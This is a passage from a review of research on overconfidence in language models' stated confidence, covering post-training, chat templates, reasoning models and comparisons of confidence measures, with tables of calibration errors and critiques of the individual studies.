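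Leng and colleagues also ran PPO with confidence requests added to the prompts but with the original reward model. Calibration was worse than with PPO-M or PPO-C, so practice at giving ratings wasn't enough, and the scoring of those ratings had to change too. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study that the reward model contributes to overconfidence, at least when the training includes confidence ratings.

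### The chat format

Instruction-tuned models almost always run in a chat format, so the format itself could contribute to their overconfidence. To separate its effect from that of instruction tuning, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models with and without the format's special markers, called the chat template. They used six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and measured answer-token probability on MMLU. The ECEs are below.

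| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, instruction tuning added 13 points to the error and the template added almost 3 more, so the template explains only a small part of the increase. Within each family, the larger model had the smaller error after tuning, but it was also more accurate, which leaves less room for overconfidence. The instruction-tuned models had gone through several stages of post-training, so the table doesn't show how much of the 13 points came from supervised training and how much from preference training.

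These figures cover all four options on each question, not only the one the model chose. Including every option tends to lower ECE and hides whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. The table shows that calibration got worse, but evidence of overconfidence has to come from other sources, including Huang and colleagues' plots on the same test.

The template's effect also depends on how the researchers ask for confidence. With P(True), in which the model judges whether a proposed answer is correct, the template increased ECE in three of the tuned models and reduced it in the other three.

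### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that models are more confident in an answer if it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the assistant's message or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They repeated this with all four options for each question.

Across the six models, confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's message than when it appeared in the user's. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Sycophancy, the tendency of models to defer to the user's opinions, would have produced the opposite result.

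The model was overconfident in this experiment. It rated each of the four options separately, so its ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, although only one option could be right. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Exactly a quarter of the options were right, so the signed gap is a quarter of the total minus 25 points. That gives overconfidence of roughly 25 to 54 points for the model's own answers and 9 to 36 points for the user's.

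Most of these "own" answers were not ones the model would have given, because the researchers also placed the three wrong options for each question in the assistant's message. In normal use, that message contains the answer the model chose, which was right about 73% of the time on MMLU for these models. Trusting that answer more than a randomly picked one would be reasonable. This reason doesn't apply in the experiment, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much harm the effect does in practice.

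The researchers also ran tests without a fixed list of options. On GSM8K, moving the answer from the assistant's message to the user's lowered confidence by 10 to 20 points on average, depending on the method, and calibration improved. Results varied widely between models. For Gemma 3 27B on GSM8K, the difference was only 2 or 3 points. For the commercial model GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points with the three methods.

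The two prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer. When asking for a percentage, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues refer to "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, and they introduce the question differently. Some of the effect may therefore come from the wording. Running the same test with "the answer" in both prompts would show how much.

They recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence, which requires no further training. Their results support this as a way to reduce overconfidence, but some remains, since the confidence ratings for answers presented as the user's still added up to well over 100%.

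They also link it to the damage from the chat template, but this effect can't explain the extra 3 points of error in the table. In that test, the model was still choosing its answer, so the conversation contained no earlier answer to favor. The template and the position of the answer seem to be separate influences.

### Parts of the network that raise stated confidence

Training experiments show what raises a model's confidence, but not what happens inside the model when it reports high confidence. Zhao and colleagues studied this in two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one and asked for the rating again.

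They selected the cases in which the replacement sharply lowered confidence and compared the network's activity before and after it. They then estimated how much each part of the network affected the gap between the model's scores for high ratings, such as 85 and 99, and for low ratings, such as 10 and 25. The most influential parts were mostly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, nearly all were feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) in the last third of the network.

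To check that these parts cause high ratings, the researchers cut 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model. This shrank the gap between the scores for high and low ratings by 74–79% on the two question sets tested. In Qwen2.5-3B, eight of the ten most influential parts for one set of factual questions were also in the top ten for each of two other sets, which suggests a general mechanism for writing confidence ratings.

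They then reduced the model's confidence by steering. They averaged the change in activity that the replacement answers had caused, and added a fraction of that average to the ten most influential parts while the model wrote its rating. The table gives the ECE before steering and at the best steering strength, on two sets of open factual questions and on MMLU.

| Model | PopQA | NQ-Open | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
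| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.492, 0.111 | 0.551, 0.103 | 0.281, 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.570, 0.020 | 0.507, 0.088 | 0.171, 0.074 |

The improvement was large on the open questions and smaller on MMLU. The best strength was chosen because it gave the lowest error on these same questions, so a strength chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Stronger steering also wasn't always better, since for Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA the error rose again above half strength.

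Zhao and colleagues found that replacing a model's wrong answer lowered its confidence by about the same amount whether the new answer was right or wrong, which suggests that these parts of the network don't detect mistakes. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B said that Henry Feilden was an architect. The researchers replaced "architect" with the right answer, "politician", and also tried "priest" and the nonsensical "board game". Across the selected questions, the gap between the scores for high and low ratings fell by 8.5 with the right answer, by 7.7 with a plausible wrong answer and by 8.7 with an unrelated one.

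Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a different effect. They kept the answer the same and changed whose message it appeared in, while Zhao and colleagues kept the answer in the assistant's message and changed its content. A model's rating therefore seems to depend both on whether an answer appears as its own and on whether it is the answer the model originally gave, neither of which is a good guide to whether the answer is right.

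Zhao and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so they can't tell whether post-training created this mechanism or strengthened one that base models already have. They suggest comparing the same model after each stage of training.

Base models seem to have part of the problem already. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models for a percentage, the average ECE on MMLU was 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the instruction-tuned models in chat format. Only a quarter of the options are right, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.25 of the 0.39, and at least 0.14 must be overconfidence. Base models' good calibration on answer-token probability therefore doesn't extend to the numbers they write, though this may be because they are bad at following a request for a percentage. Either way, post-training can't be the only source of inflated stated confidence.

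## Does reasoning make a model's stated confidence more or less inflated?

Reasoning models usually state less inflated confidence than instruction-tuned models from the same family, but they are still overconfident on hard questions. Two 2025 papers seem to disagree about this. Yoon and colleagues conclude that reasoning models express their confidence better, while Mei and colleagues conclude that these models are typically overconfident and become more so when they reason longer.

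The papers conflict mostly because they make different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compare reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones. Mei and colleagues test only reasoning models, and their claim about longer reasoning rests partly on questions that the models always got wrong. Still, small reasoning models can be more overconfident than their instruction-tuned counterparts on obscure factual questions.

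### Reasoning models and their instruction-tuned counterparts

Yoon and colleagues tested six reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, against instruction-tuned models from the same four families. They drew 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA ask for short factual answers. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Each model worked through the question, assessed its own reasoning and then chose one of ten confidence bands. Some reasoning models rarely assessed their reasoning unprompted, so the researchers inserted the opening sentence of the assessment.

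The factual sets are the most informative because reasoning doesn't raise accuracy much there, so it can't improve calibration through higher accuracy. The table gives the instruction-tuned model's figure first and the reasoning model's second.

| Models | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8%, 72.7% | 0.129, 0.042 | 51.7%, 49.1% | 0.297, 0.195 |
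| Qwen2.5, OR1-Preview | 71.8%, 73.8% | 0.129, 0.052 | 51.7%, 47.0% | 0.297, 0.219 |
| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 81.4%, 82.4% | 0.084, 0.029 | 64.0%, 57.0% | 0.246, 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 71.5%, 68.7% | 0.130, 0.104 | 51.1%, 45.2% | 0.302, 0.288 |

The reasoning model had the lower ECE in all eight comparisons. This held even on NonambigQA, where all four reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts and so had more room to be overconfident.

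The size of the improvement is less certain. The TriviaQA figures for Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen differ by almost 9 points. When the researchers repeated the comparison on five resampled sets of 1,000 questions, the average ECE was 0.100 for Qwen2.5 and 0.051 for R1-Distill-Qwen, a difference of about 5 points.

Reasoning made these models less overconfident without making them underconfident. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the 85% and 95% confidence bands, though it was right only 72% of the time. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range of bands, and its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated above 60%. But it rarely went below 55%, a pattern Yoon and colleagues report for reasoning models in general. A model that rarely goes below 55% and gets fewer than half of its answers right, as three of these four did on NonambigQA, must be overconfident overall.

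Across all six question sets, Yoon and colleagues count 33 of 36 comparisons in which the reasoning model was better calibrated. However, the figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places in every main table, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Leaving both models out reduces the total to 24 comparisons. The count of 33 also matches the results only if calibration is judged by the Brier score and AUROC, without ECE. The reasoning model has a lower ECE in 22 of the remaining 24 comparisons, which is still a strong result, and does better on all three measures in 20.

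In three comparisons, the instruction-tuned model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. An instruction-tuned model tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, the model picked the closest option and stated 85%. Because a missing answer indicated a mistake, these two confidence levels were enough to rank the answers fairly well.

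The advantage of reasoning models also depends on how they report confidence. When models wrote a plain probability such as "0.95" instead of choosing a confidence band, calibration got worse for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models still had the lower ECE in all four pairs tested on TriviaQA, but in only one pair on NonambigQA. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.380, against 0.374 for Qwen2.5, though its confidence better separated correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.770 against 0.672. Yoon and colleagues consider plain numbers a poor way to collect confidence, but many other researchers use them, so their results may show less benefit from reasoning.

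### Which parts of the reasoning matter?

Reasoning models differ from their instruction-tuned counterparts in both training and how they answer. Yoon and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' better calibration to the reasoning itself, specifically to considering alternatives, checking, and backtracking, which they call slow thinking.

To test this, they cut each chain of thought short at regular points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model give an answer and a confidence at each cut. On the two factual datasets, accuracy stayed fairly stable as the chain grew. Most reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as the chain went on. Instruction-tuned models did not improve this way, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

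They then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought, mostly with GPT-4.1, and had the model state its confidence given the edited version. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Part removed from the chain | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| The explicit assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
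| Alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| The whole chain | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking did about as much harm as removing the whole chain, although accuracy hardly changed. The explicit assessment of confidence made little difference. A model therefore seems to benefit more from reasoning about the question than from assessing its own confidence.

But the edits overlap, since removing alternatives can also remove expressions of doubt. In one example, the model has to name the country whose highest order is the Order of the Elephant. In the original chain, it suggests Denmark, considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and repeatedly expresses doubt. In the version without alternatives, only the link to Denmark remains, and the expressions of doubt are gone. If that is typical, losing phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" explains part of the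 worse calibration in the fourth row. Removing those phrases alone accounts for roughly half of the increase in ECE on both question sets.

The expressions of doubt mainly lowered R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence, while the backtracking also helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Without the expressions of doubt, the model became more overconfident but ranked its answers better, with AUROC on TriviaQA rising from 0.782 to 0.837. It chose almost exclusively between 95% and 65%, and the answers it gave 95% were generally right. Without the alternatives and backtracking, AUROC fell to 0.734.

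*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also treats the wording of the reasoning as a cause of inflated confidence. Every model it tested was overconfident, and suppressing the word sequences that contributed to overconfidence gave better calibration than letting the models reason normally.

Slow thinking also improves calibration in models that developers haven't trained for it. Yoon and colleagues put three reasoning chains from R1-Distill-Qwen into the prompts of three instruction-tuned models as examples. ECE fell for all three models on both factual datasets. On TriviaQA, it fell from 0.135 to 0.091 for Qwen2.5, from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE-3.5 and from 0.150 to 0.029 for GLM-4. GLM-4's improvement looks larger than it is because the comparison uses a two-step prompt that suited the model badly. With the ordinary prompt, its ECE was already 0.084.

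Qwen3 allows a similar test because the same network can answer with or without slow thinking. When models chose a verbal label with no number attached, thinking mode reduced Qwen3's ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. These figures don't have the copying problem. Together with the examples in the prompt, they are good evidence that the style of reasoning affects calibration, not just the training behind it.

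However, making the model continue reasoning by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished chain didn't necessarily improve its calibration further.

### Does longer reasoning inflate confidence?

Mei and colleagues asked four commercial reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On the three hardest question sets (GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA), confidence was typically above 85%, and all four models were overconfident. Gemini and o3-mini were the worst, while Claude was the best calibrated. These findings are consistent with the results above, because a reasoning model can be overconfident and still be less so than its instruction-tuned counterpart.

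The researchers compared low, medium and high reasoning effort in Claude and o3-mini, the two models whose effort they could control. On average over all the question sets, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. The abstract nevertheless states, based on this experiment, that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning".

The effect depended on whether accuracy improved. On GPQA, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. This is evidence that longer reasoning can inflate confidence, though it comes from one question set and two models. Extra reasoning is unlikely to help a model that never learned the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

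The GPQA result also shows that models can become more confident without becoming more overconfident. If those figures are percentage points and nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the models' mean confidence rose by about 5 points, but their accuracy rose more, so their calibration improved.

Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 points for Claude. ECE equals mean confidence when every answer is wrong, so the models became more confident in these mistakes.

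But the same thing can happen to a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model gives every answer 50% confidence after brief reasoning and is right half the time. After long reasoning, it has corrected some mistakes without introducing new ones, so it is right 70% of the time, and it gives every answer 70% confidence. Its confidence matches its accuracy in both cases, but has still risen by 20 points on the 30% of questions it got wrong both times. The analysis leaves out every question that longer reasoning fixed, so it can't show whether a model has become more overconfident overall.

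In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) make the same claim about longer reasoning, with weaker evidence. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small instruction-tuned model, 47 questions designed to trigger common mistakes, such as whether "All A are B" and "All B are C" imply that all C are A. They set the amount of reasoning through the prompt, and the model then rated its confidence from 0 to 1. Each mean confidence below is the accuracy plus the reported signed gap.

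| Instruction in the prompt | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 95.4% | +49.3 |
| Reason for two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | +24.9 |
| Solve step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | +33.6 |
| Try several approaches and check | 73.9% | 98.4% | +24.5 |

The heaviest reasoning halved the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, although the paper claims in its subtitle that reasoning budgets "induce overconfidence". Confidence was close to its maximum throughout, so almost all of the change came from accuracy. The paper bases its argument on ECE instead, which it reports as 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with brief reasoning and 0.015 with the heaviest. Those ECE values can't be right if they come from the same answers as the signed gaps, because ECE is never smaller than the signed gap.

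Hiremath and Hiremath explain the supposed drift as "hypothesis lock-in". The chain starts from a guess, later steps favor it, and the chain's growing consistency raises the stated confidence. Some errors did persist in this way. For example, the model gave a wrong "yes" to the question about A, B and C at a confidence of 1.0, both without reasoning and after a few sentences of it. But in the formal version of the explanation, reasoning never changes the initial guess, while accuracy in the experiment rose by 28 points.

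They acknowledge the study's other limits. Only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable, and the rejected ones may have included many hedged answers, whose exclusion would make the model look more overconfident than it was. They tested a 70-billion-parameter model only without reasoning, so the study can't show what longer reasoning does to a larger model. They also did not test any model trained to write long chains of thought.

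### Higher accuracy or lower confidence?

Overconfidence can shrink because confidence falls or because accuracy rises. On TriviaQA, accuracy barely moved, so the improvement for R1-Distill-Qwen must have come mostly from lower confidence. On harder reasoning problems, the improvement seems to come mostly from higher accuracy.

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared different kinds of post-training. Their instruction-tuned models included Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each size, they also tested a distilled model, fine-tuned on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, and a version of the distilled model with further reinforcement learning. They separately compared the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The models reasoned step by step and gave a confidence from 0% to 100%.

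On all four sets of reasoning problems, distillation lowered ECE at both sizes and reinforcement learning lowered it again. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter models and the DeepSeek pair. It also includes accuracy plus ECE, which is an upper limit on mean confidence.

| Model | AIME accuracy, ECE | AIME confidence limit | GPQA Diamond accuracy, ECE | GPQA Diamond confidence limit |
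|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (instruction-tuned) | 9.7%, 0.752 | 85% | 39.4%, 0.411 | 81% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 65.7%, 0.240 | 90% | 62.6%, 0.217 | 84% |
| Skywork-32B (reinforcement learning) | 51.3%, 0.183 | 70% | 63.6%, 0.174 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (instruction-tuned) | 23.0%, 0.570 | 80% | 48.5%, 0.354 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 68.0%, 0.136 | 82% | 68.7%, 0.082 | 77% |

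If nearly all of the error is overconfidence, mean confidence was close to these limits. In that case, distillation made Qwen2.5 slightly more confident, and its ECE fell only because its accuracy rose so much. On AIME, the instruction-tuned model stated around 85% confidence and got fewer than one in ten answers right, while the distilled model stated around 90% and got two thirds right.

On AIME, by contrast, Skywork was 14 points less accurate than the distilled model it came from but still had a lower ECE, so its confidence must have been lower as well. Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves calibration beyond what distillation achieves, even on subjects outside its training. Skywork was trained on mathematics, and its ECE also fell on science questions. The DeepSeek comparison supports their conclusion less directly, because R1 differs from V3 in more than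 reinforcement learning.

The reasoning models' stated confidence was less inflated, and it also separated correct answers from incorrect ones better, so accuracy isn't the whole explanation. On AIME, AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.813 for the distilled model and 0.928 for Skywork. But reasoning models often don't sound less sure on hard problems.

Zeng and colleagues also found that models stated lower confidence on science questions when their reasoning chains were longer. This need not contradict the finding that confidence rises with reasoning effort, because raising the effort setting changes how models reason about the same questions. Longer chains tend to come from harder questions, on which models are less accurate and less confident.

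### Hard factual questions and "I don't know"

The improvement didn't carry over fully to SimpleQA and FreshQA, two sets of factual questions that the models could decline to answer. The table lists the instruction-tuned model first, then the distilled model, then the model trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has no distilled version in this comparison. ECE covers only the questions each model attempted.

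| Family | SimpleQA ECE | FreshQA ECE | Questions not attempted, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.625, 0.719, 0.705 | 0.436, 0.523, 0.514 | 1136, 102, 103 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.623, 0.702, 0.624 | 0.438, 0.483, 0.442 | 2492, 76, 63 |
| DeepSeek | 0.515, 0.324 | 0.356, 0.299 | 480, 81 |

Distillation made calibration worse on both sets. Reinforcement learning reversed nearly all of this decline at 32 billion parameters but little of it at 14 billion. Only the much larger DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than its instruction-tuned counterpart.

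The reasoning models also declined far fewer questions, though the smaller ones gave hardly any more correct answers. On the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model was right 3.7% of the time. Its ECE on those questions was 0.717, so its average stated confidence was roughly 70–75%.

This difference in attempts also distorts the ECE comparison, because the instruction-tuned models skipped many of the questions they were likely to get wrong. On questions that all three 32-billion-parameter models attempted, the gap was smaller, with an ECE of 0.591 for the instruction-tuned model, 0.640 for the distilled model and 0.600 for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

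These results are the hardest to reconcile with the TriviaQA table, because both studies compare R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B on factual questions and reach opposite conclusions. The datasets differ in difficulty. The distilled model answered 73% of questions correctly on TriviaQA and 49% on NonambigQA, but only 36% on FreshQA and 7% on SimpleQA. The studies also differ in how the models reported confidence. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, while Yoon and colleagues used ten confidence bands and found that the distilled model's advantage on NonambigQA vanished when it gave a plain number instead. Running SimpleQA with the ten bands would show how much of the disagreement comes from the format.

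Reasoning doesn't always make a model less likely to say "I don't know." Zeng and colleagues point out that in OpenAI's tests on factual questions, o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o and declined more questions. They think that when open reasoning models decline less often, this may reflect a weakness in how developers train them, which seems plausible. Rewarding only right answers favors guessing over declining, because a guess sometimes earns the reward and "I don't know" never does.

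### Reviewing an answer before rating it

Mei and colleagues also tested whether a reasoning model can correct its confidence by reviewing its work. A fresh copy of the model read the original reasoning and rated how likely the answer was to be right, but didn't change the answer. In one version of the prompt, they asked only for a rating. In a stricter version, they asked the copy to find flaws, and in the strictest, they also hid the original confidence.

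On average across three models and the three hardest question sets, the neutral prompt made ECE slightly worse. The prompts that asked for flaws generally improved it, most of all on SimpleQA. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became less overconfident, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. The share of Claude's answers with a confidence of 90–95% nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues suggest that something in Claude's implementation might be responsible, but they couldn't check because the model is closed.

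Many models will become less confident when asked to look for flaws, whether or not they find any, and any general drop in confidence improves an overconfident model's calibration. If the review detects mistakes, confidence should fall more on wrong answers than on right ones. The study reports only calibration errors for the review, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

Zeng and colleagues had each model answer and then evaluate its own confidence in a second turn of the same conversation. This raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.324 to 0.551, whereas the critical review by a fresh copy had reduced its overconfidence on the same set. The critical review's request to find flaws could explain the difference. So could the tendency of chat models to rate an answer more highly when the transcript shows it as their own, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in instruction-tuned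 models.

### Results from 2026

The reasoning models in these experiments all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The results from 2026 are mixed. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence correlated more strongly with the chance of being right in reasoning models than in chat models. Reasoning models also rounded less, giving a multiple of 5% in 61.1% of their ratings, compared with 91.4% for chat models.

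Reasoning shows no such advantage when models give a range instead of rating a single answer. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), models estimated quantities and gave ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. No combination of model and reasoning effort produced ranges that contained it more than 44% of the time, so every combination was overconfident by at least 51 points. Across the nine reasoning models, extra effort had no consistent effect on the size of the errors, and the models without reasoning were about as overconfident. Giving a range may be harder than rating a single answer because the model must also judge how far off its estimate could be.

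## Do token probabilities, answer frequencies and stated confidence agree on the direction?

The three measures often disagree. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of its final answer is usually too high, because the reasoning has already determined the answer. Answer frequency, measured on the same model and questions, can be too low, about right or too high. Stated confidence is usually too high, with or without reasoning. Even without reasoning, changing the prompt can shift an answer's probability from too low to too high.

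### Why a chain of thought raises the probability of the answer

When a model has argued for option C and then writes "so the answer is", the next token is almost certain to be "C", whether or not the argument was sound. A probability of 99% at that point measures how well the letter fits the preceding text, which is a poor guide to whether C is right.

Answer frequency doesn't have this problem, though it comes from the same model. For a question x, a chain of thought r and a final answer a,

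$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

Sampling many replies at temperature 1 and counting the answers estimates the left side of the equation, P(a | x). Reading the token probability after one chain gives a single P(a | x, r) from the right side. That value leaves out the chance that the model would have written a different chain and reached a different answer.

Answer-token probability and answer frequency can err in opposite directions. In an invented example, six of ten chains end in C, three in B and one in A, and the model assigns 99% probability to the final letter of each chain. Across many such questions, the most common answer is right 75% of the time, and the second most common is right the rest of the time. A single reply is right 52.5% of the time (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), so the answer-token probability is overconfident by 46.5 points. The most common answer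 has a frequency of 60% and an accuracy of 75%, so the answer frequency is underconfident by 15 points.

Token probabilities and answer frequencies can differ when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. If it answers with a single letter and no reasoning, both estimate the same number because there is no chain of reasoning to sum over.

### The same questions with and without reasoning

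*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models twice on the more than 15,000 questions of MMLU, once answering with just a letter and once after step-by-step reasoning. The average probability of the chosen option was higher with reasoning for all seven models. The increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones, though right answers already had higher probabilities and so had less room to rise. The table gives ECE without and with reasoning.

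| Model | All questions | Questions with the same answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11, 0.28 | 0.06, 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11, 0.29 | 0.06, 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31, 0.38 | 0.22, 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23, 0.24 | 0.17, 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22, 0.30 | 0.14, 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21, 0.18 | 0.12, 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13, 0.11 | 0.07, 0.09 |

Reasoning made the two OpenAI models more accurate, which leaves less room for overconfidence and can make them look better calibrated over all questions. The last column removes this effect by including only questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning, so accuracy is unchanged. Only the probabilities changed on these questions, and ECE rose in all seven models. Since the probabilities moved toward 100%, the added error is almost certainly overconfidence.

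One of the study's examples doesn't fit the explanation about the letter matching the text. A model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis. Its reasoning listed bradycardia (a slow heartbeat) as a symptom, but it chose bradycardia anyway. That answer was correct, and its probability was about 10 points higher than without reasoning, even though the reasoning contradicted it. In another example, a coherent but mistaken chain led to a wrong answer at 94%, compared with the 99% or more that was typical after correct reasoning. So the probability after a chain of thought can still give some information about errors, but within a narrow range near 100%.

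Researchers had already seen this kind of overconfidence in base models. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the first LLaMA models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, a few worked examples that included explanations. The models were consistently overconfident on four sets of commonsense and science questions. With four examples, LLaMA-30B got 64% of CommonsenseQA right and had an ECE of 0.283. All three sizes of LLaMA gave a wrong answer to a question about what you would do if you were curious but blind and paralyzed, and they assigned their answers probabilities of 50%, 87% and 97%, from the smallest model to the largest.

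Nakkiran and colleagues found the opposite for base models with chain of thought, which were underconfident on mathematics when measured by answer frequency. The difference in questions could explain some of this. But we would also expect both results if each chain makes its own answer nearly certain while separate chains reach different answers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that both chain of thought and fine-tuning can harm calibration. They found that Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat were more accurate but worse calibrated than their LLaMA base models. Their evidence on chain of thought is weaker, because they mainly compare reasoning questions with simpler classification tasks. Fu and colleagues provide better evidence that chain of thought can harm calibration, because they keep the questions fixed.

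### Vision-language models

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the confidence measures with and without reasoning. It tested four instruction-tuned vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on four sets of questions about pictures: pet breeds (Oxford-IIIT Pet), general knowledge about a scene (OK-VQA), expert-level exam questions (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and mathematics with figures (MathVista). Answer probability is the product of the answer's token probabilities, and answer frequency comes from ten replies per question.

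This gives 16 pairs of model and question set. Without chain-of-thought reasoning, answer probability had the lowest ECE in 13 of them. With it, answer frequency had the lowest ECE in 13 and tied for lowest in one more. Reasoning raised the ECE of answer probability in 13 pairs and lowered the ECE of answer frequency in all 16.

The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Each cell lists the result for the instruction-tuned model without reasoning, then for the same model with a chain of thought, then for a separate "Thinking" version trained to reason.

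| Question set | ECE of answer probability | ECE of answer frequency | Accuracy of one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.061, 0.170, 0.228 | 0.143, 0.103, 0.117 | 79.3%, 76.2%, 77.2% |
| OK-VQA | 0.199, 0.270, 0.341 | 0.227, 0.217, 0.180 | 55.9%, 52.1%, 56.0% |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.485, 0.525, 0.433 | 0.528, 0.336, 0.284 | 38.1%, 46.0%, 56.6% |
| MathVista | 0.214, 0.224, 0.189 | 0.242, 0.135, 0.082 | 63.6%, 70.4%, 80.3% |

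The pet pictures are the clearest case. Reasoning doesn't help a model recognize a breed, and accuracy fell slightly. But the calibration error of the answer probability nearly tripled with a chain of thought and nearly quadrupled in the Thinking version.

Welch and colleagues describe the effect as overconfidence, but ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and they give neither signed gaps nor calibration plots. They did group the questions by whether reasoning corrected the model's answer, made it wrong or left it unchanged. The answer probability tended to rise in every group, including the questions the model got wrong both with and without reasoning. This rise alone doesn't establish overconfidence, because a model that started out underconfident could become better calibrated as its probabilities rose.

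For some models, comparing ECE with accuracy shows that the miscalibration is overconfidence. A model that gives every answer a probability near 100% has an ECE close to its error rate. The Thinking model's error rates on pets, MMMU-Pro-Vision and MathVista are 22.8%, 43.4% and 19.7%, and its ECEs are 22.8, 43.3 and 18.9 points. Heavy underconfidence could in principle produce the same figures, but only by coincidence on all three benchmarks.

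With reasoning, Gemma3-4B was overconfident on MMMU-Pro-Vision by both answer probability and answer frequency. Its answer probability had an ECE of 0.682, and its accuracy was 18.9%. The underconfident part of the error can't be larger than the accuracy, so at least 49.3 of the 68.2 points are overconfidence, and the signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is at least +30 points. The same calculation for answer frequency, with an ECE of 0.542 and an accuracy of 20.3%, gives a signed gap of at least +13 points. Answer frequency can therefore improve with reasoning and still be badly overconfident. For most of the other model-benchmark pairs, the published numbers don't determine whether answer frequency is overconfident or underconfident.

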